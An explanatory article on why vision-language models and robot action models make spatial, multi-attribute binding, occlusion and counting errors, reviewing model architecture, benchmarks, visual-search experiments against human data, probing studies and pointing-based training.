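# Spatial, multi-attribute and occlusion errors of vision-language models in counting and robot manipulation

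## How a vision-language model answers a question about a scene

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures, and robotics researchers build robot controllers on top of them. VLMs are good at naming the objects in a picture, but they make more mistakes when the answer depends on where objects are relative to one another, on several attributes of the same object, or on an object that is partly hidden. For example, a robot sent to fetch the small red mug behind the kettle may face all three difficulties at once.

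### From pixels to words

Most current VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a large language model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, whose weights are public, is one example. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model first resizes the image so that each side is a multiple of 28 pixels, then cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide. The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of 1,280 numbers. Its layers also mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch of red glaze can include information about the handle beside it. Four of the 32 layers mix information across the whole image, and the other 28 mix it only within windows of at most 8 by 8 patches.

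The connecting network, or merger, then joins each group of four neighbouring patch vectors into one and converts it to the language model's vector width. The resulting vectors are the visual tokens, each representing a square of 28 by 28 pixels.

From here on the language model treats the picture much as it treats words. As *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it in a summary of the same model, the patch vectors simply join the text in the language model's context, like any other token. The model reads the visual tokens and the question together, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, writes one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?*, write the whole path as a single formula:

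$$A = f_{\text{LLM}}\big(\text{concat}(g_{\text{proj}}(f_{\text{vision}}(I)),\ E_q)\big)$$

Here *I* is the image, *E_q* the question turned into vectors, and *A* the answer. The function *g_proj* is the connecting network.

The formula has no step that produces a list of objects. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that the encoders in some early systems gave the language model a separate token for each candidate object or region. A patch-based encoder supplies a regular grid instead, so one mug spreads over many tokens, and a single token may hold the edges of two mugs. The model has to work out from the vectors which colour, size and place belong together. Qwen2.5-VL tags every visual token with its row and column in the image, but it still has to work out the position of each object.

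The grid can also be coarse. Google's Gemma 3 cuts an 896-by-896-pixel image into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token therefore covers 56 by 56 pixels, and the tip of a spoon handle could occupy a small corner of one. Newer designs are meant to keep more detail. The model described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also takes features from three depths of the vision encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model.

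Researchers suspect that errors arise at several points along this path. In their survey *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025) point to the encoder, which is trained more to match images with words than to represent geometry accurately. In *Do Vision–Language Models Understand 3D Scenes or Just Catalogue Objects?*, Maheshwari, Sahu and Verma (2026) traced failures in one eight-billion-parameter model to the merger, though they present this as a finding about that model alone.

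A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained further to control a robot. It processes camera images and an instruction as a VLM does, but outputs movements. *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two main ways to produce them. RT-2 and OpenVLA divide the range of possible movements into intervals and output each movement as tokens, just as a language model outputs words. Models such as π0 pass the VLM's internal vectors to a second network, called an action expert, which computes the movements.

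Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark*, built a VLA of the second kind for simulated household tasks. It uses images from one head camera and two wrist cameras to plan 32 movement commands at a time, each with 23 numbers for the torso, arms, grippers and mobile base. A robot like this never has to state which mug it is targeting, so an observer can tell only from where the arm goes.

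### Six objects on a table

An example scene is a table with a camera at its near edge. A kettle stands in the middle. A large red mug is to the left of the kettle, a small red mug is to its right, and a small blue mug is further right. A plate lies between the kettle and the camera. A spoon lies behind the kettle, with only the end of its handle showing.

| Question or instruction | Right response | Wrong response | Error |
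|---|---|---|---|
| Is the kettle left of the large red mug? | No | Yes | Relational |
| Pick up the small red mug. | Takes the small red mug | Takes the small blue mug | Filtering |
| What lies behind the kettle? | A spoon | Nothing | Occlusion |
| How many objects are on the table? | Six | Five | Wrong count |

A relational error is a mistake about a spatial relation such as left of, behind, on or inside. The order of the objects matters in these relations. If the large red mug is left of the kettle, a model that recognizes both objects and the word "left" but not their order will wrongly answer yes when asked whether the kettle is left of the mug.

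The phrase "small red mug" is a conjunctive constraint, meaning that only an object with all the named attributes satisfies it. Selecting or counting only the objects that satisfy it is called multi-attribute filtering. In a filtering error, the model includes an object that meets only part of the description or leaves out one that meets all of it. Objects that share some of the target's attributes but are not the target are called distractors. Here they are the large red mug, which has the right colour, and the blue mug, which has the right size. One proposed cause of these errors is the binding error, in which a model attaches an attribute to the wrong object, for example by reporting a large blue mug on this table.

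Occlusion errors can occur when one object hides part of another from the camera. The model may miss the partly hidden object, mistake it for something else or misjudge where it is.

A wrong count can come from any of these. A model that finds five objects has probably missed the spoon. If it counts two small red mugs, it may have ignored size, and if it finds three mugs to the right of the kettle, it has ignored the spatial relation. It may also have perceived the scene correctly but miscounted. The number alone rarely shows the cause, so a useful test changes one thing at a time, such as removing the kettle from in front of the mugs or making all the mugs one colour.

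Recent models still make mistakes on questions like this. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of tasks that people find easy, includes a question about how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The question combines a position with a missing attribute, and models from several companies got it wrong.

### Immediate answers and single tries

A model asked how many mugs are on the table can answer "three" immediately, or it can first list the mugs, point to each one, zoom in on the space behind the kettle and check its total. A model gives a single-pass answer after one look at the image, without written reasoning, pointing, further views or checking. A single try means only that the model gave one response per test item, and that response may include pages of reasoning.

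Papers often use "single pass" to mean one try per question. Maheshwari and Sahu's team, for instance, specifies a "single inference pass per sample" for six models but turns on thinking mode for all of them, so each model reasons before it answers. The team's scores therefore don't show how the same models perform when they answer immediately.

The term "single pass" is confusing partly because each pass through the network yields only one token of text. A model that reasons for a thousand tokens has made at least a thousand passes, even if a paper calls this a single pass. The wording of a prompt also doesn't show whether the model reasoned before answering. Chen and Huang's team ask only for the letter and text of the chosen option, but a reasoning model can comply after a long stretch of reasoning that never appears in the reply.

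Better evidence comes from running the same model with and without thinking. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) does this for twelve open-weight models and reports separate results for each mode. It tests its four frontier models only with thinking on, so it gives no single-pass scores for the strongest models.

Testing a model only once per question can also overstate its reliability, because a model that counts the mugs correctly once may miscount them on the next attempt. This matters a good deal if the model is controlling a robot. One of the research questions behind *Humanity's First Exam* is whether models fail easy tasks because they lack the ability or because they use it inconsistently. One response per question cannot distinguish between these explanations.

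### How tests score an answer

Multiple choice is the simplest format. Blind guessing scores 25% on average with four options and 50% with yes or no. This is the chance level, and it is needed to interpret any score. A model can also beat chance by giving the same answer every time, for example by always answering "two" in a test where that is the right answer to most of the counting questions. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* therefore also reports the score of the best constant answer. It describes a test with a fixed answer layout on which one model scored 100% by choosing the third option every time.

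When a VLM scores far below chance, it is usually because many of its replies are not valid answers. Chen and colleagues tested the VLM from the π0.5 robot model on four-option questions, where guessing would average 25%, and it scored 0.9%. They counted unreadable replies as wrong, so the score reflects the model's failure to produce a valid option as well as any spatial misunderstanding.

Open questions lack the help that multiple-choice options give. In *SPATIALAB*, Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026) asked models and people spatial questions about cluttered real photographs in both formats. The best model scored 54.93% with options, and a different model scored highest without them, at 40.93%. People's scores also fell, from 87.57% to 64.93%, so the format explains some of the difference in scores between tests and some of the models' difficulty.

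Exact match is stricter still, since an answer earns credit only if every part of it is right. When asked for the number of mugs of each colour, a model that miscounts one colour by a single mug scores zero, the same as a model that gets every colour wrong. If a model gets each of six counts right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all six right only about 53% of the time. Blind guessing scores close to zero. Readers need the individual counts alongside a low exact-match score to tell whether the model was nearly right or far off.

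In a pointing test, the model answers with a location in the image. Chen and colleagues accept a point if it falls on the target object. In a more tolerant version, they also accept near misses of about 20 pixels in a 720-pixel-wide image. The chance level is the share of the image that the target covers, which is tiny for a spoon handle.

Physical success is the natural measure for robots, but it mixes understanding with motor skill. A robot fails whether it reaches for the correct mug and stops short or grabs the wrong mug. The same team separates the two cases. Strict success in a reaching task requires the robot's hand to touch the named object. Soft success also counts an attempt that touched nothing if the hand came closer to the named object than to any distractor. The team separately measures how often the robot committed to the wrong target. In one task, placing a carving knife,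 their basic VLA headed for the correct side in most attempts (70.8% soft success) but completed far fewer (29.2% strict success).

A robot can also pick the right object without using the instruction. If the small red mug always stood on the right during training, the robot may fetch it regardless of the instruction. Some of the team's scenes contain only two candidate objects, so a robot choosing at random would be right half the time.

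### Left and right need a viewpoint

The small red mug is to the right of the kettle from the camera's position, but to the left for a person sitting across the table. Both descriptions are correct because they use different frames of reference. A frame of reference is the viewpoint and set of directions that give words like "left" and "behind" their meaning.

*Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a scene with a ball near a car and a woman standing nearby. The ball is behind the car from the camera's viewpoint, to the left of the car from the woman's, and to the right of the car from the car's own. English speakers who name no viewpoint usually mean the camera's, or their own. The nine VLMs in the study also tended to use the camera's viewpoint, but they were inconsistent and performed poorly when the question specified another one.

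The meaning of "in front of" varies between languages. In English the plate is in front of the kettle because it is nearer the viewer. In Hausa, a West African language, the farther object is in front, because "front" follows the direction the speaker faces. Chen and colleagues use a rule like the Hausa one and state in the prompt that the object farther from the camera is "in front of" the nearer one. Under that rule the spoon is in front of the kettle. A model that sees the scene perfectly but uses the ordinary English meaning will answer incorrectly because it has not followed the instructions.

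Researchers also have to decide how wide an angle each direction covers. Lee and colleagues use the half-circle centred on the direction, so an object diagonally ahead and to the left counts as both "left" and "in front".

People seldom specify a viewpoint when giving orders to a robot, whereas a benchmark can state its rule above each question. Chen and Wei (2026) warn in *AlloEgo-VLM* that this omission in everyday descriptions could cause serious robot errors. The problem is worse for a robot whose cameras move, because the camera's left can change during the task. For placing tasks, Chen and Huang's team avoid this by measuring left and right from the robot's body.

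### From naming objects to moving them

General tests of visual question answering mostly covered what objects were present and what they looked like. CLEVR (2016) and GQA (2019) introduced more structured questions, CLEVR with artificial images and GQA with a more systematic question format. According to the comparison of benchmarks by Wasi and colleagues, Visual Spatial Reasoning and What's Up, both from 2023, concentrated on simple spatial relations. Benchmarks aimed at robots, such as EmbSpatial-Bench and RoboSpatial, followed in 2024 and 2025, as did VSI-Bench, which uses video. The scenes also became more crowded, and the photographs in SPATIALAB contain about 21 objects on average, about 12 of them only partly visible.

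Two surveys from 2025 classify the tasks given to these models. Yu and colleagues sort them into basic perception, spatial understanding and planning, and found models competent at basic perception but consistently weaker at the other two. Liu and colleagues sort them by the kind of thinking they require, for example whether a question concerns a fixed scene or requires imagining a change to it.

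The BEHAVIOR-Spatial benchmark of October 2026 combines questions, pointing tasks and robot tasks about the same kinds of scenes, so researchers can check whether a model that answers correctly also acts correctly. Scores have risen quickly since the surveys. On the benchmark's single-image questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 64.7%, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 82.1%. The best open-weight model in the comparison, the eight-billion-parameter Molmo2-8B, scored 51.8%. Researchers need open weights to examine a model's internals, so most explanations of why VLMs make these errors come from studies of models that perform well below the best ones.

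## Finding an object defined by two features at once

Psychologists study a simpler version of finding the small red mug in a task called visual search. A person looks at a display of simple items, such as coloured letters, and reports whether a target is present or where it is. Researchers vary the number of items, known as the set size, and record how response time and accuracy change.

Suppose the target is a green L. If every other letter is red, people find the target about as quickly among fifty letters as among five. Psychologists call this feature search, or disjunctive search, and say that the target "pops out". If half of the distractors are red Ls and the other half are green Ts, neither colour nor shape alone identifies the target, and the task is called conjunctive search. Each added distractor shares a feature with the target and can interfere with finding it. According to *Categorical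 grouping is not required for guided conjunction search*, response time then rises almost linearly with the number of items, and the classic theory puts the increase at about 20 to 40 milliseconds per item.

### Feature-integration theory and the binding problem

Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, explained the difference by dividing perception into two stages. In the first stage, the visual system registers simple features, such as colour and orientation, separately and across the whole scene at once, which is enough to detect a single patch of green. In the second stage, attention moves from one location to the next and combines the features at each into an object. Conjunctive search requires this second stage, so every extra item adds time. *Parallel Distractor Rejection as a Binding Mechanism in Search* explains that selecting a location helps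 because features elsewhere lose their influence, leaving few that could be combined wrongly.

The theory is an answer to the binding problem. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) defines binding as the ability to tell which features belong to which objects when a scene contains several. A record that lists only "red, green, L, T" fits both a display with a red L and a green T and one with a green L and a red T. People who must answer too quickly to attend to each item sometimes report combinations that are not there, such as a red square when the display contains a green square and a red circle. Psychologists call these errors illusory conjunctions.

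VLMs may have a similar problem. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that they process all their visual tokens in parallel, with no explicit step that selects a location. But the comparison is loose, because a visual token already combines colour and shape from one small square of the image, and a model that writes out its reasoning can draw on the visual tokens again for every word.

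### Early results from 2024

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested four models on visual search: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the results are mainly of historical interest. In the flat images, the feature condition showed a green circle among red circles, and the conjunctive condition showed a green L among red Ls and green Ts. A second set of images used computer-rendered spheres and cubes. Each image had between 4 and 50 distractors, and half of the images contained the target.

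All four models were perfect at feature search, whatever the number of distractors. In conjunctive search, they scored about 90% with five objects, and their accuracy fell substantially as more objects were added. The prompt told the models to describe each shape and its colour before answering, and they made these mistakes despite doing so.

The comparison is not quite even, because the conjunctive condition required the models to tell an L from a T as well as to combine features. In the feature condition, the prompt asked whether there were any green shapes, so the models did not have to recognize a shape.

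A second experiment by the same team tests binding more directly. The models listed the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. The researchers counted the "feature triplets" in each scene, sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features could report a yellow X. The models erred most often in the scenes with the most triplets, as the binding account predicts. But the error score also included omissions. Scenes with many triplets tend to repeat colours and shapes, so a model could also do badly by losing track of which objects it had already listed.

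Campbell and colleagues take these errors as a sign that VLMs have learned reusable features. Their flat scenes use 15 colours and 15 shapes, so a system that represents every combination separately needs 225 representations. A system that represents colours and shapes separately needs only 30 and can apply what it learns about red triangles to other red things, but it can also mix features up, which the first system cannot do. The researchers also expect that extra training on crowded scenes would help only if the models lost some of this flexibility.

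### A 2 among 5s

Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, tested visual search more thoroughly. Their main task was to find a 2 among 5s, or a 5 among 2s, with every digit turned to a random angle. There were three conditions:

- In the disjunctive condition, the target had a unique colour.
- In the shape conjunctive condition, all the digits had the same colour. The 2s and 5s consist of the same line segments, so only the arrangement of the segments identified the target.
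- In the shape-colour conjunctive condition, the target was, for example, the only red 2 among red 5s and blue 2s.

Each display contained between 0 and 99 distractors. The models had to identify which quarter of the image held the target, so chance was 25%. They were instructed to begin with the answer, so these are single-pass answers. Thirty people did the same task with three seconds to look at each display.

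The table gives the average accuracy in each condition, followed by the correlation between accuracy and the number of distractors. A correlation near zero means extra distractors made no difference, and a negative one means accuracy fell as their number rose. The model accuracies are averages over the four quarters of the image.

| | Disjunctive | Shape conjunctive | Shape-colour conjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|
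| People | 98% | 64% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 85% (0.02) | 56% (−0.27) | 41% (−0.24) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% (−0.07) | 59% (−0.16) | 37% (−0.22) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57% (−0.14) | 42% (−0.22) | 30% (−0.15) |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 55% (0.01) | 42% (−0.10) | 31% (−0.10) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32% (−0.16) | 28% (−0.12) | 27% (−0.05) |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 35% (0.02) | 28% (−0.02) | 26% (−0.01) |

GPT-4o shows the classic pattern. Its accuracy does not decline when the target has a unique colour, but it clearly declines in both conjunctive conditions, with correlations of −0.27 and −0.24. Because each trial is either right or wrong, even a steep fall in accuracy produces a small correlation.

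The other models fit this pattern less well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo also lost some accuracy in the disjunctive condition, where people lost none. Llama 3.2 11B's results were flat because it was close to guessing in every condition. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the reverse pattern, declining most in the easiest condition, the only one where it started much above chance. In the shape-colour condition, it chose the bottom right quarter in 96% of trials.

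Burden and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on the shape conjunctive task. Its accuracy rose from about 57% to 80% after 100 examples and to 83% after 1,000. The improvement extended to displays with up to 99 distractors, though the training displays had at most 49, and to finding a T among Ls. It did not extend to the shape-colour condition, so the model had become better at telling shapes apart in a crowd but not at combining shape with colour.

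Pop-out in artificial displays may not carry over to photographs. Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, asked models to name the features in which one object differed from the rest. GPT-4o scored 89.2 out of 100 on artificial displays and 47.6 on photographs. Some of this gap exists because the question was harder for photographs, which had seven possible features instead of three, often with more than one correct.

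### Reasoning tokens as a substitute for reaction time

Human studies rely on reaction time, which has no clear equivalent in a model that answers immediately. A reasoning model, however, writes a variable amount of text before it answers. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) measures effort by the number of reasoning tokens in this text. If a model searches roughly as humans do, it should use more tokens as a conjunctive display grows, but about the same number for a feature display of any size.

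In the feature displays, the target was a red T among black Ts. In the conjunctive displays, it was a red T among red Ls and black Ts. Displays had 4, 8, 16 or 32 items, with 25 displays containing the target and 25 without it at each size. For comparison, Wick used a public dataset of 75,910 human trials.

Every model was perfect at feature search. Results for the largest conjunctive displays varied widely:

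| Model | Accuracy with 32 items | Extra tokens per added item, target present |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | – |
| o4-mini | 54% | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking off | 90% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking on | 98% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 0.9 |

The models almost never reported a target that was absent, so GPT-4o must have answered "no" to nearly every large conjunctive display. o4-mini did poorly even with reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 can be compared directly with and without reasoning, but the difference is small, with 45 of 50 answers correct in a single pass and 49 of 50 with reasoning.

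In feature search, no model wrote more than about half a token extra per added item. In conjunctive search, GPT-5.5 wrote about five extra tokens per added item, and the average number of tokens it wrote for each kind of display followed human reaction time fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.73. Claude Opus 4.8's token use did not follow human reaction time (0.21). Claude Opus 4.8 sets its own reasoning length and typically used about five tokens per display. Its score was still near-perfect, which shows that a strong model of mid-2026 could find the target among 32 letters with hardly any written reasoning.

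When the target is absent, people have to check more of the display before they can answer. Each added item took them 25.7 milliseconds when the target was absent and 9.2 when it was present. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, writing 2.9 extra tokens per item when the target was absent and 5.0 when it was present. Wick suggests that the models may not be checking item by item, or may write more to confirm a target they have found. The reversal depends on the display. When GPT-5.5 searched for a black T among black Ls, it matched the human pattern, adding 12.5 tokens per item when the target was absent and 3.8 when it was present.

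The models also differed from people in which searches were hard. People easily spot a tilted bar among vertical ones, so they should have no trouble confirming that none is tilted. Claude Opus 4.8 was right in only 51 of 100 displays where every bar was vertical, no better than guessing. GPT-5.5 got all 100 right but used a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 when it had to rule out a vertical bar among tilted ones. The wording of the question changed along with the display, so the words "tilted" and "vertical" may explain part of these results.

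GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are the newest models in any of these search experiments, and both are older than GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether a similar error curve has a similar cause

*Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison between people and models. It gave the same displays to 1,250 people and three small Google models: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with thinking switched off, and Gemma 3 27B. The target was a plain yellow square, or a yellow cube in the rendered scenes, among up to 255 other items. The models replied with a single digit, so their answers are single-pass.

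The models made more errors on the kinds of display that caused more errors in people, with a rank correlation of 0.82. This does not strongly support a shared mechanism, because a display that is hard for people is likely to be hard for any observer. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar relationship in a task without a target defined by two features. People and models had to pick the odd one out of six geometric figures, and the models tended to be less accurate on figures that took people longer (a correlation of −0.73). The team argues that people solve such problems by attending to parts of the image in turn, while the models work step by step only in text. That could be right, but the correlation would also appear if some figures were simply more complex.

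Zhang and colleagues compared two conditions with the same total number of items. In one, the distractors were yellow circles and blue squares. The other also included blue circles. People did better with the blue circles, probably because they ignored everything blue. In a display of 128 items with a target, this leaves 43 yellow items to check instead of 65. The models did worse with the blue circles. Burden and colleagues found a similar pattern. People did slightly better when colour could narrow the search for a digit than when all the digits had one colour, while all six models did worse.

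The models' mistakes also differed from people's. People took longer when the target was absent but made fewer errors. The Google models often gave the same answer almost every time. With yellow circles and blue squares, they missed at most 9% of targets but reported a target in more than half of the largest displays that had none. In the hardest rendered scenes, they missed up to 79% of targets but almost never reported one that was absent. An average error rate close to 50% can therefore result from a strong preference for "yes" or "no", and is weak evidence of what the model perceived.

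Accuracy can fall as items are added even when a single feature defines the target. When Burden and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find the largest of many circles, its accuracy stayed steady if the target was much larger than the others. If the target was only slightly larger, accuracy averaged 43% and fell as circles were added. The Google models missed about half the targets among 256 items when the only difference was a fine texture on the distractors.

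Limited image resolution is a likely cause in these cases. Gemma 3 represents an image with 256 visual tokens, so a display of 256 items leaves an average of one token per item. At the model's standard image size, each square would be about 23 pixels wide and 41 high, smaller than the area one token covers. Such coarse encoding can preserve an unusual colour more easily than the corner of a square. The difference between feature and conjunctive search results could therefore be partly due to the difference between detecting colour and detecting fine detail.

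A comparison in the same study suggests that this is not the full explanation. In the flat images, the models rarely failed to find a yellow square among yellow and blue circles, even in large displays, so they could tell squares from circles at that size. When blue squares replaced some of the circles, errors in large displays rose to 40–50%. The items were no smaller or more numerous, but the models now had to determine that the same item was both yellow and square.

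Low resolution and poor binding may not be separate causes of error. If a yellow circle and a blue square fall within one visual token, that token's vector has to represent two colours and two shapes, and the model may be unable to recover which colour went with which shape. This would not matter if every object were a circle. Campbell and colleagues found that GPT-4v listed all the features of six objects correctly in 85% of trials when the objects shared one image, and in every trial when they were split into pairs, with one pair per image. They attribute the improvement to reduced interference, but separate images may also have given each object more visual tokens.

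Wick tested the effect of resolution by blurring the conjunctive displays while leaving every letter in place. GPT-5.5 found the target at every level of blur. It used more tokens only when the letters were reduced to smears a few pixels wide, and sharp displays took at least as many tokens as mildly blurred ones, so small letters don't explain the extra effort for this model. Claude Opus 4.8 used too few tokens for the test to be informative. Blurring also leaves the number of objects per visual token unchanged, so it doesn't test whether crowding within tokens causes binding errors.

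Even in people, a rising curve does not prove that attention moves from item to item. *Going Beyond the Data as the Patching (Sheaving) of Local Knowledge* notes that the slope may not reliably separate feature search from conjunctive search, and Zhang and colleagues cite models in which people examine many items at once with limited capacity. The curve is even weaker evidence for a VLM, which could lose the link between colour and shape when it encodes the image, or keep the link but fail to use it when answering. To tell which happened, researchers have to examine the model's internal vectors or change how it answers. For example, *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) proposes having the model point to one object at a time.

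## Answering in one pass or pointing to objects one at a time

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* reports both kinds of test. A team from Princeton University and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, looked inside small open-weight models for signs that similar objects interfere with one another, then trained models to point to every object before answering. Pointing here only means writing an object's coordinates as text, though robots can use it to mark what to pick up. A model that points this way handles objects one at a time, much as people do according to feature-integration theory.

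### Interference between similar objects

The team first examined how Qwen2.5-VL-7B represents colour and shape. Each image showed one letter (L, T, H or E) in one of four colours at one of 81 positions. For each of the 16 combinations of letter and colour, the researchers averaged the vectors of the patches containing the letter over the positions, then compared the averages for similarity.

They compared the results with two ideal patterns. In a shared-feature code, a red L partly resembles a red T and a green L because it shares one feature with each. In a code with a separate entry for every combination, a red L resembles only another red L. The model's similarities correlated at 0.93 with the shared-feature pattern and 0.63 with the separate-entry pattern. The 0.63 is weak evidence for separate entries because the two ideal patterns overlap. If sharing one feature makes two objects half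 as similar as identical ones, the patterns correlate with each other at about 0.63, so a pure shared-feature code would produce about the same number. LLaVA-1.5-7B (0.83 and 0.56) and Gemma-3-12B (0.62 and 0.46) also matched the shared-feature pattern more closely, though Gemma matched neither very well.

The team then looked at attention, the weights a language model gives to earlier tokens, including the visual tokens, when it writes a new one. A map of these weights over the image shows which parts of the picture the model is using. The displays contained 50 letters, one of them the target. About a third of the distractors shared the target's colour, a third shared its shape and a third shared neither. The distractors that shared a feature with the target received more attention than those that shared neither.

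The team concludes that this interference causes binding errors. The attention result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, since a person looking for a green T would also look mostly at green letters and Ts. The team averaged attention over images and did not compare the trials a model got right with those it got wrong.

### Whether the image vectors keep colour and shape together

In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) tested vision encoders without a language model to see whether the image vectors preserve the link between colour and shape. Their main encoder was Google's SigLIP, which turns an image into 729 patch vectors. They left the encoder unchanged and trained probes, small models that read a property from another model's vectors, to name the colour and shape of a target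 among 10 to 50 distractors.

The researchers varied only how they combined the patch vectors before the probe read them:

- A global readout averaged all 729 vectors.
- A foveated readout, named after the fovea, the part of the eye with the sharpest vision, learned to give a few patches most of the weight. Nobody told it where the target was.
- An oracle readout used only the patches that covered the target, to show how much information was there to find.

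Each display was paired with a version in which the target had swapped its colour or shape with another object, so both contained the same colours and shapes overall. A probe was counted as correct only if it got both displays right. In a second task, which used photographs, the probe had to name the colours of two objects of the same kind, such as the upper and lower of two animals.

| Readout | Artificial displays | Photographs |
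|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 2.8% | 1% |
| Global average | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Foveated | 93.5% | 17.0% |
| Oracle | 99.3% | 33.0% |

Averaging fails because the target is small. If a change to the target affects *M* of the *N* patches and shifts their vectors by $\overline{\Delta x}$ on average, the global average shifts by only

$$\Delta z \approx \frac{M}{N}\,\overline{\Delta x}$$

A target in these displays covered roughly four to nine patches, so the shift was about 1% of the change in the target's own patches. Changing the irrelevant objects affected the average 7 to 15 times as much as changing the target. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* similarly found that the single summary vector some encoders produce held less than half of the information about which features belonged together, while the full set of patch vectors held almost all of it.

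A VLM such as Qwen2.5-VL passes all its visual tokens to the language model, so it does not have to lose the link this way. The results suggest that a language model often receives the right information but fails to select it. However, the objects in the artificial displays were well apart, so the displays did not test the hard case of two objects within one visual token. On the photographs, even the oracle readout was right only a third of the time. Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute this largely to unreliable labels and objects with several colours, so the photographs are weaker evidence about whether the encoder lost anything.

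### Training the same model to answer directly or to point

If the patches hold the information, a model that processes them one object at a time should make fewer binding errors. The Princeton and Mila team tested this by training copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same images but different answers.

One copy learned to answer in a single pass. For visual search, its prompt was just the name of the target, such as "blue H", and it answered true or false. For counting, it received no prompt and answered with a number. The other copy learned to write a numbered list of objects before answering. It worked across the image in a fixed order, giving each object's horizontal and vertical coordinates, then its shape and colour. In visual search, it could stop the list as soon as it had included a target.

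Both copies became nearly perfect at the search displays used for training, which had 50 letters and at most one target. The team then tested them on colour and shape combinations that had not been targets before, with up to 50 targets per display. Only the pointing copy stayed accurate, even though a target should be easier to find when there are more of them. The direct copy must have learned something other than how to look for a blue H. It might have learned to notice a single odd letter, which would no longer work with 30 targets.

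In the counting task, both copies learned to count the numbers of objects they had trained on. When tested on 11 to 15 objects, more than in training, the direct copy's accuracy fell to 0%, while the pointing copy continued to count well. The pointing copy also did better when the objects in the test images were more or less varied than those in training. The main text gives the training range as 5 to 10 objects, while the appendix lists 6 to 10, with 400 scenes for each number. This discrepancy does not affect the result, since both give the same test range.

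A score of exactly 0% suggests that the problem lay partly in which numbers the direct copy would give as answers. This training included no correct answers above ten, so the direct copy may have stopped producing larger numbers. The pointing copy had not been trained to write an eleventh entry either, but it only had to continue a numbered list and then copy the last number.

The team tested whether the numbering alone explained the improvement. One version kept the numbers, colours and shapes but replaced the coordinates with dots, and another gave each object's description before its coordinates. Neither performed as well as the original format, which puts the location immediately before the description. The direct copy still performed poorly with a longer prompt. Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B showed similar trends.

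In a separate study, pointing also worked better than answering directly, but direct answers failed much less severely. In *Getting to the Point*, Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on artificial images of one to nine objects and tested them on images of 10 to 18. The table shows the percentage of correct counts on the larger scenes. For the last column, the researchers counted the model's points instead of using the total it wrote.

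| Model | Direct, before training | Direct, after training | Pointing, model's total | Pointing, number of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 21 | 31 | 19 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 23 | 32 | 46 | 95 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 19 | 30 | 72 | 92 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 47 | 46 | 97 | 98 |

Direct training left Qwen2.5-VL 7B at 32% here, compared with 0% in the other study. Differences in method may have contributed to the gap. Alghisi and colleagues included a question with every image and used a light form of training that leaves the original weights unchanged. The Princeton and Mila team changed all the weights and trained the direct-answer copy without a question, so that copy may have lost more of its earlier ability to count.

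The last two columns of the table separate finding objects from adding them up. Qwen2.5-VL 7B marked the right number of objects in 95% of the images but reported the right total in fewer than half. Once the trained models had the coordinates, they added up the written list and barely used the picture. When the researchers supplied correct coordinates with a black image, accuracy in scenes of up to nine objects changed by less than two percentage points. When the list was longer than any in training, InternVL3.5 still added it up almost perfectly, but the other three models often got the total wrong.

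The models needed coordinates to build the list. Those trained to write an "X" for each object instead of its coordinates lost 60 to 91 points of accuracy in the larger scenes. Qwen2.5-VL 7B tended to write Xs without stopping, probably because a row of Xs doesn't show which objects the model has already counted.

### Search heads

A model could write correct coordinates without examining the objects one at a time, for instance by locating them all at once and then listing them. To see how a model does this, the Princeton and Mila team studied Molmo-7B, an open-weight model that its developers had trained to point. As Molmo listed the objects in photographs, its attention moved from one object to the next, although its training had not specified where it should attend. Layer 19's centre of attention was the closest to the coordinates the model was writing.

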